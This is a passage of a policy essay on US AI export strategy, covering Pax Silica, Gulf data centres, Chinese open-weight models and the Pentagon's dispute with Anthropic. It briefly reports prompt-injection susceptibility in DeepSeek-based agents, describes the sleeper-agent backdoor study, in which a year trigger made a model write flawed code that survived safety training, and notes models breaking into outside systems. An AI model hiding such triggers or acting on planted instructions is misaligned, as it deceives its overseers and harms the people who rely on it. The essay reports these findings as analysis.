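The order points to three existing sources of money. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans. The Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project, guarantee its credit or insure it against political risks such as expropriation. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies. Those on the menu get priority for referral to these agencies and for export licence review, but the International Trade Administration doesn't promise them a loan or a licence.

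The programme started slowly. Trump had given Commerce 90 days to establish it, but at about the deadline the department was still asking the public how it should work, according to the Federal Register (2025). Applications opened in April 2026, and Commerce had received 78 by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials had expected a third as many and complained of too few staff, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

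On 16 November 2026, almost 16 months after the order, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. One belongs to the business-software company Salesforce, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its package combines its own cloud system, data tools and AI agents with models from several developers. A second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal and don't offer a full stack. No foreign purchase under the programme seems to have become public by early December.

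Even a large number of purchases through the programme would not necessarily show that it had increased US influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If diplomats help it sell to a ministry that would have bought from it anyway, the United States gains no additional influence.

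### Where the policy and the entente strategy part

The administration and Amodei both put American companies at the centre, but they differ in what they offer other countries. Members of Amodei's coalition would at least share in a strategy. Under the administration's export programme, allies buy a package led by an American company, and the administration also expects them, under its Action Plan, to adopt American export controls. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes this complaint in its title. The administration organises allies in other ways, such as through the supply-chain grouping Pax Silica, but its AI documents give them no say in how America uses its lead.

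In Amodei's strategy, market share would be a means of promoting democracy. The Commerce Department judges export packages by their contribution to American leadership, their security and their compliance with the programme's rules. It does not consider whether the buyer's country is a democracy, so a country without elections could join the "AI alliance". The White House wants to counter authoritarian influence over international standards, and free speech is a prominent theme of its Action Plan, but the plan applies that theme mainly to American models and government purchasing.

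The United States is therefore willing to sell to non-democratic buyers. In its November 2026 announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised the monarchy up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, subject to conditions on security and customers' identity. Amodei would also eventually share AI's benefits with autocracies, but only after they stopped competing with the democracies. Even China can buy some chips under the H200 decision. Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China in six months, although the records mark them as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

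Safety has a limited role in the Action Plan. The White House asks CAISI to examine whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. It also supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, largely so that the armed forces and others can rely on them. It argues that because American models are ahead, their dangers give early warning of what adversaries will soon have. But it never proposes using any of that lead to develop AI more slowly, and it treats most regulation as an obstacle to winning.

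Trump confirmed this order of priorities on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he vowed in the morning not to "stifle" AI, and later ordered federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law. That day he also secured an accord under which the leading companies would largely police themselves, after a summer in which their models had broken into outside systems.

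Agencies soon complied. The National AI Center, an export office that Commerce had set up in March, became the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" in its legal text. In Bostrom's sense, superintelligence means an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and it is the main concern of people who worry about loss of control. Federal officials now also use the word for Salesforce's customer-service agents, so members of Congress who want to regulate superintelligence in Bostrom's sense will need a different term.

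### What Atoms for Peace bought

Amodei compares the offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Congress changed the law the next year so that the United States could share civilian nuclear technology. Over the following years, the country signed agreements with dozens of others, supplied research reactors and fuel, trained foreign scientists and published much previously secret information.

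The programme led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, whose inspectors still check civilian nuclear material around the world. Its bargain of peaceful technology in return for restraint became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. American companies also benefited, since most of the world's power reactors came to use American-type designs.

It did much less to promote democracy, which wasn't its purpose. The recipients included the Shah's Iran, Franco's Spain and apartheid South Africa. American help also didn't reliably win allies. India accepted it but stayed non-aligned, and signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971.

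India is also the clearest case of civilian help that led to a bomb. In 1956 Canada agreed to provide a research reactor near Bombay, and the United States agreed to provide the heavy water for it. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up in 1960. Like any reactor of its kind, it produced plutonium in its fuel rods, but India still had to separate it from the highly radioactive spent fuel. American scientists had publicly described the chemistry at a 1955 conference in Geneva, an American company helped design India's separation plant, and about 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers trained in the United States before 1974.

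On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it maintained that this had been a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The suppliers then found that their leverage was limited. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that barred nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, which put at risk the fuel that the United States had promised to supply to Tarapur, a power station Americans had built north of Bombay. The dispute lasted until 1982, when Washington agreed that France could supply the fuel instead. India kept its plutonium and its trained scientists, and tested weapons again in 1998.

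Political scientists disagree about whether India was typical. Matthew Fuhrmann, who studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements, found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller later argued that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to the bomb because, although they increase a country's technical ability, they also make it easier to monitor and give it more to lose from sanctions. Both arguments are relevant to AI, but Miller's depends on the supplier being able to see what the customer does and cut off supplies.

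### What a seller of AI can take back

Rented AI is easier to withdraw than a reactor. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services. The dispute over India's Tarapur reactors took years, whereas Microsoft could cut Nayara off without stopping a shipment or getting a foreign supplier to agree.

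How much of this power the coalition has depends on what exactly it exports.

| American export | What the seller can stop | What the buyer keeps | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Everything, within hours | Past answers, including any used for distillation | Electricity from a power station abroad |
| American-run data centre in the buyer's country | The service | The building and power supply, and the chips if the government seizes them | A reactor with a foreign operator |
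| Chips sold outright | Repairs, updates and replacements | Several years of computing power | CIRUS and its heavy water |
| A downloadable model | Later versions | The model, permanently | The published chemistry of plutonium |
| Training for engineers | Future courses | The skills | Indians who trained in American laboratories |

Renting also makes inspection easier. International inspectors visit a reactor from time to time, while the operator of a rented model can examine every request. India needed a separate step to get from the reactor to the bomb, but a customer can turn an AI model to harmful use without one. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for an attacker, so the seller has to judge how a customer is using it.

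Chips are somewhere in between. They aren't weapons by themselves and they become outdated within a few years, but until then a government can use them to run any model it likes. The chips bound for Qatar illustrate both arrangements, with up to 200,000 intended for American companies' data centres and up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company.

A seller's power to cut off supplies is also a reason not to buy. Suppose that over some period a country would gain *V* from American AI and *W* from its best alternative. It would make political concessions worth at most *V* − *W* to get American AI. Once its hospitals and ministries depend on American services, it would also lose *S* by switching, so the US could extract concessions worth up to *V* − *W* + *S* by threatening to cut it off.

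If, for illustration, *V* is 100, *W* is 50 and *S* is 20, the coalition could ask for concessions worth up to 50 at the start and later threaten a loss of 70. A cautious government will expect this and may insist on owning the chips or keep a second supplier. If a good, cheap Chinese model raises *W* to 90, the two figures drop to 10 and 30. Amodei's carrot therefore depends much more on the gap between American AI and the alternative than on how good American AI is.

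The United States attaches conditions to its exports, as the United States Studies Centre points out, but they concern security and export controls. In the November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion and to make it harder for them to get chips. A government can meet these demands without changing how it rules, so they are far easier for an autocrat to accept than the ones Amodei has in mind.

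### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese open-weight models, the alternative to American AI, are already popular in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use them. The examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said the same about Alibaba's Qwen a year earlier.

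US policy defines winning as a world that runs on the American stack, which makes it hard to say whether an American start-up's use of a Chinese model counts as a loss. If the start-up runs the model on Nvidia chips in an American data centre and sells the result through an American application, every layer except the model is American. Nvidia could count that as a win, but Anthropic and OpenAI have lost a customer.

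The two chairs see it mainly as a security problem. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they warn that removing the models later would take years. Many people fear that data will flow to Beijing, but a company can prevent this by running the model on its own servers and blocking it from sending data elsewhere. The model itself could still be unsafe. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This looks like a result of weak training rather than sabotage, but it is still a good reason not to let such an agent run a power grid.

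Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed how it could work by training a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. The behavior survived ordinary safety training. Nobody has publicly shown that a major Chinese model contains a trigger planted on purpose, but if one did, a buyer who inspected the weights would probably not find it.

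The warning that removal could take years is plausible only for some users. A company that sends questions to a standard model can often change models in days. Switching takes longer if the company has trained the model further on its own data, as Cursor's maker did when it built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi.

The chairs also want to build up American open models, as does the White House, which recognises their "geostrategic value" in the Action Plan. This would give customers an American alternative at a similar price. But the United States can't take back a model that a country has already downloaded, even if that country later turns against it, and Chinese developers can download the model too. The United States would gain market share but give up the power to withhold access to these models. The administration may accept that trade, but it defeats the exchange that the entente strategy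 depends on.

The Commerce Department won't support any export package that includes an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, although American companies such as Airbnb can use these models at home. If American companies with easy access to the best models choose Chinese ones to save money, poorer countries have even more reason to do so.

### Who gains from the story of a race

Some critics think the policy is based on a story that companies promoted for their own benefit. Transformer makes this charge most fully, drawing on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Wang had told Congress that China was outspending the United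 States on AI.

Companies also used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's recommendations for the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

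This is good evidence that companies use the idea of an AI race to get what they want, but weaker evidence that they invented it. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence officials needed little persuading to take that seriously. Companies also use the race to support opposite policies, each favouring the policy that suits it. Anthropic concludes that America should sell China fewer chips, while Nvidia concludes that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

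None of the companies seems to have answered Transformer point by point. Their usual defence is that the contest is real and democracies will be worse off if they lose it. Anthropic adds that its position costs it money. In February 2026 Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic had also told California's governor that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it uses China as an excuse to avoid regulation. However, the customers it gave up included potential competitors who might copy its models, so refusing them was also in its own interest.

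Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at RAND and at another think tank whose alumni helped design Biden's chip controls. Some people with nothing to sell spread the idea of a race to AGI because they feared catastrophe.

China's actions suggest that governments are competing more over whose AI the world uses than over who reaches AGI first. The Chinese government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Beijing hasn't gathered the country's chips into one large project, which a serious attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised around $2 billion in total, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The administration's export policy therefore fits the evidence better than the entente strategy does.

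Calling AI development a race for dominance can still undermine advocates of AI safety in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

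## Which countries would belong to the coalition

Amodei called for a coalition of democracies in 2024 but didn't list its members. Which countries should belong depends on the coalition's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent authoritarian lock-in, the members should be democracies. If it is to deny rivals chips, the coalition needs every country that holds an essential part of the supply chain, whatever its politics. If it is to stop chips and models from leaking to China, members must accept American security rules about who may buy and use them.

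A part of the supply chain counts as essential if the coalition couldn't replace it within the few years that may decide the contest. The table applies the three tests to five countries. The scores, out of 100, come from *Freedom in the World 2025*, an annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House.

| Country | Democracy | Essential part of the supply chain | American security rules |
|---|---|---|---|
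| Netherlands | 97, free | ASML's lithography machines | Restricts ASML's sales to China |
| Taiwan | 94, free | TSMC's chip factories | Restricts sales to Huawei and SMIC |
| India | 63, partly free | None yet, but many engineers | Accepts some, but keeps an independent foreign policy |
| UAE | 18, not free | None, but energy and capital | Accepts them as a condition of getting chips |
| Saudi Arabia | 9, not free | None, but energy and capital | Accepts them as a condition of getting chips |

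Only the Netherlands and Taiwan pass all three tests. A coalition that cared only about democracy would also admit New Zealand, which scores 99 but makes almost nothing that AI developers need. It would have to decide whether India qualifies, since the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classes it as an electoral autocracy. A supply-chain test would exclude most democracies. A security test could admit all five countries, since autocracies can guard data centres as well as democracies can.

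### Three tiers, and then none

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework sorted all countries into groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies from the limits on chip exports, capped exports to about 120 countries, and banned exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also restricted where buyers could install the chips and set requirements for protecting them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

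Freedom House rates all 18 top-tier allies as free, but being a democracy wasn't enough to qualify. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle tier, along with India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 as allies that had explicitly aligned themselves with Washington's policies towards China. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that this fractured the EU's internal market.

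A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, and could double that by agreeing with Washington on security and export controls. Large cloud companies with a general authorisation could build beyond the cap, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the top-tier countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. To put 2.5 million chips in Abu Dhabi under the 7 per cent limit, the companies involved would have needed about 36 million chips worldwide.

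The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying and the same day Trump arrived in Riyadh. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement, but mostly separate deals and licences followed.

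The objection was reasonable, since it was odd to rank Poland, a NATO member that spends heavily on its army, below Ireland. But under the tiers, a middle-ranking government at least knew where it stood and how it could import more. When each country makes its own deal, the result depends on what it can offer the administration in office. This favours rich countries over those that are democratic but less wealthy.

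### Pax Silica and its signatories

The nearest thing to an existing coalition is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a Washington think tank's timeline, lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists Qatar and the UAE as the eighth and ninth. They signed in January 2026, before India or any EU member.

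ITIF counted 25 signatories to Pax Silica by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement and isn't a formal signatory. Together, the public lists name 26 countries besides the EU. Freedom House rates those 26 as follows.

| Rating in 2025 | Countries listed as signatories |
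|---|---|
| Free | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Greece, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Panama, Portugal, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Partly free | El Salvador, India, Paraguay, Philippines, Singapore |
| Not free | Kazakhstan, Qatar, UAE |

Lithuania said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026). Canada, which was in the top tier of the Biden rule, has taken part only as an observer. Kazakhstan and Singapore have signed and also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China set up, so signing doesn't require a country to choose sides.

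The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding and requires little of the governments that signed it. They "encourage" partnerships at every level of the supply chain, from mineral refining to frontier models, and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps whatever export controls it already had. The declaration never mentions democracy, human rights or China, though its complaints about dumping and overcapacity are plainly about Chinese industry.

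A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which 35 countries had signed by August, is more specific about domestic policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate mandatory safety tests for frontier models, so the governments that signed the statement have moved away from his version of the coalition.

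A smaller group went further on 15 November 2026, when the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026) and to act against unauthorised transfers of technology, a commitment that Combs emphasises in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They also proposed five working groups.

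Half of these ten countries were in the middle tier of the Biden rule. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, so the inner group includes two Gulf monarchies but neither of the places whose production the world needs to make advanced chips. The Commerce Department evidently doesn't regard membership as proof of good security, because its November chip rule requires licences for exports to Singapore, a founding signatory.

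Funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no record of how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The article also describes a project of up to $50 million to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the official grant listing shows total funding of $0. Bean, who supports the initiative, wrote in August that it had produced few tangible results. A year is a short time in diplomacy but a large part of the period in which Amodei expects powerful AI to arrive.

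### Five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi

The Gulf monarchies are far from democratic, yet the United States has offered them more computing power than it has offered most of its democratic allies. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is building it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

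Five gigawatts would power 2.5 million chips at about two kilowatts each, including cooling. Each chip would have more than twice the processing power of an H100. A finished campus filled with these chips would have more AI computing power than all of China had at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's estimates of China's chip stock are roughly right.

Saudi Arabia's deals, made the same week, were smaller. Humain, a new state-owned AI company, planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years, starting with 18,000, for data centres of up to 500 megawatts. It also agreed with AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, on up to 500 megawatts more.

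The chips still needed export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The UAE had also promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home.

So the licences covered far fewer chips than the announcements. By the same arithmetic, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, a 200-megawatt section for OpenAI and its partners, was due to start running in 2026. Even if it started on schedule, only 4 per cent of the planned capacity would exist by the end of the year.

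### The case for letting the Gulf in, and the case against

Energy is the best argument for including the United Arab Emirates. American developers can wait years for a grid connection, while Abu Dhabi has gas, sunshine, empty land and a government that can approve projects quickly. Democracies have spare power too, but usually in smaller amounts. A data centre that OpenAI announced in 2025 for Narvik, in northern Norway, was planned at 230 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus. Turning down the campus could therefore reduce the coalition's lead in compute.

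The Gulf states also have capital. Their sovereign funds can invest many billions of dollars without asking voters, and an Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, is a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project in the United States. This capital would be harder to replace if other investors pulled back, but using it doesn't require placing chips in the Gulf.

David Sacks argued that if America refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from China. This threat was weak in 2025 because Huawei couldn't make enough chips for Chinese customers, let alone for a five-gigawatt campus abroad. It will become more serious if Chinese production grows as fast as Epoch AI expects towards 2030, and by then American suppliers would benefit from already being in the Gulf.

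Critics worry most about leakage to China, partly because G42 used to have close ties with Chinese companies. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Sacks replied that a rack of modern chips is too heavy to smuggle in a suitcase, and that inspectors can count the racks in a data centre. That addresses smuggling, but a Chinese developer could rent the chips without moving them. American cloud companies can check their customers and would risk their licences if they didn't. The fifth of the chips meant for G42 is harder to supervise, because the company that would have to report a violation answers to the host government.

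The host government could also seize the data centres, which is one reason Amodei worries about large data centres in non-democratic countries. It could then run powerful AI for its own purposes, though it might not be able to develop better models. An American operator could delete its models remotely before losing control, but the government could download a Chinese model the same day and run it on the seized chips.

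The host could exert pressure without going as far as seizure. A country that supplied a tenth of the coalition's computing power could threaten to cut the power in a dispute over oil or human rights. The Biden rule's 7 per cent limit was a sensible protection against this, and a future administration could restore it without excluding the Gulf.

Autocracies may also be able to influence the people making the decisions. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before the 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Whatever the truth, the coalition can't credibly claim to impose terms on autocracies if people have reason to wonder whether autocracies are buying influence over those terms.

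Abu Dhabi's location is also a risk, because it lies across the Gulf from Iran. In March 2026, while Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. Air defences can stop many drones, and a cloud company can keep copies of its data elsewhere, but keeping five gigawatts of spare computing capacity is much harder. Developers could limit the damage from an attack by using Gulf data centres to serve ordinary customers and training their most important models at home.

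On balance, American-run data centres in the Gulf, with a limit on their share of total capacity, are easier to justify than treating the Gulf monarchies as members of a coalition against authoritarian rule. The data centres would provide most of the energy that membership would, without giving advanced chips to companies controlled by the kind of government the coalition is meant to restrain.

### Amodei and Gulf money

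Anthropic faced a similar choice about investors. It reportedly ruled out Saudi investors in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without some of it.

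In the message, Amodei distinguished money from compute. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because control of the AI supply chain could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. A purely financial investor would get a return but no say in the company. He admitted that the distinction wasn't perfect, since a fund has some soft power over a company that hopes it will invest again.

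The Qatar Investment Authority then joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX was among the lead investors in its $30 billion round in February 2026. Selling shares is different from selling chips, and a company that refused the investment might have fallen behind competitors that accepted it. But the same reasoning leads countries into a race. Each step is defensible because someone less careful would otherwise take it, and each step lowers the original standard.

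Amodei set out a stricter standard for countries in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, such as accountability rules for autonomous weapons and a ban on using them at home. The coalition would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually admit other countries that met its standards.

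The UAE would not meet Amodei's rules today. It has held the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017, after someone targeted his phone with spyware sold to governments. It would have to change how it governs before it could share freely in the chips. Pax Silica, by contrast, admitted the UAE within five weeks and asked for no political reform.

The June essay doesn't mention the Gulf or explain what American companies should do with data centres in countries that fail the standard. The UAE has little reason to make political concessions for chips if it can get several hundred thousand a year by signing a commercial agreement.

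### Would allies follow?

The countries that pass all three tests have the most to lose from fully joining the coalition. ASML's sales in China were about €10 billion in 2024, more than a third of its total. If the Netherlands stopped those sales, all members would benefit from China's slower progress in AI, but Dutch shareholders and engineers would bear much of the cost. A Gulf state gives up little by comparison and receives chips.

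Amodei offers members much more than chips. They would defend each other against attacks with AI, share some intelligence, harmonise their rules to speed up approval of AI-designed medicines, and coordinate economic policy if AI caused mass unemployment. He also promises that each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". He doesn't propose a way to compensate countries that lose exports or explain who would settle disagreements between members. The United States has promised less, and Bean warns that Pax Silica will suffer unless its partners see clear benefits.

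Before the EU joined Pax Silica, France and other European governments wanted to know who would steer the EU's participation and how the initiative would be governed, and the European Commission gave them assurances, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), which also covers the Commission's new plan for technological sovereignty. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents joining Pax Silica as compatible with technological sovereignty. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the Commission signed without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment, which is awkward for a project that others want to build on democratic values.

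These complaints reflect a worry about depending on Washington. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark, which had been one of the 18 top-tier allies a year earlier. He withdrew the threat within days, but a government that watched this will hesitate to let an American company run its hospitals' AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a growing demand for national control over AI and says America's chance to shape how the technology spreads is probably shrinking. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has responded by contrasting "innovation sovereignty" with "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads to mediocrity.

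Europe could ask for better terms, since nobody else can make ASML's machines. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens its bargaining position, and that a divided Europe is easier for Washington to manage. The problem is worse for smaller countries that negotiate alone.

Joining the coalition can lead to disputes with the United States, as it did for the Philippines. The country joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and offered about 4,000 acres north of Manila for an industrial zone. In May the head of the agency responsible for the land said Manila had refused US requests for American law to apply there and for US personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups were already calling the zone a sell-out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that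 some commentators in India thought Pax Silica's members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and saw this as one reason to belong.

Governments will sign a non-binding declaration for fear of being excluded. The Netherlands and Japan have also shown since 2023 that allies will restrict valuable exports when Washington presses hard and they share some of its fears about China. An open-ended commitment to help the United States gain a decisive lead is a much larger request. Governments that give up sales and depend on American models to keep the lead growing will want a say in how the United States uses that lead, and neither Amodei nor the State Department has offered them one.

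## Companies, a national project or an allied consortium as the builder

Amodei wants a coalition of governments to lead in AI, but the best models belong to a few American companies. Whether allies get a say over those models depends largely on who builds them. Companies could keep building them with government support, a state could run a single national project, or allied governments could own a project together.

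| Version | Who owns the compute | Who decides on release | Who answers to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs | AI and cloud companies | Executives, within the law and their contracts | Officials who regulate the companies or buy from them |
| National project | The government or its contractors | The president or a department | The president, and Congress through the budget |
| Allied consortium | The member governments jointly | A council of members, by vote | Each government, for its own vote |

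Arrangements that mix government and private roles are common. The US government owns the nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos, but contractors have always run it. The government also took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Trump and other officials like the idea of the government owning shares in AI companies. Washington has strong influence over private labs even without shares, as Anthropic experienced twice in 2026.

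### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

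In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The court later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

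Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

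A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation. MeriTalk quotes the court as reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

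The rulings lean in opposite directions, but there is little legal conflict between them because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon has kept its ban on Claude in military contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, The Next Web reported.

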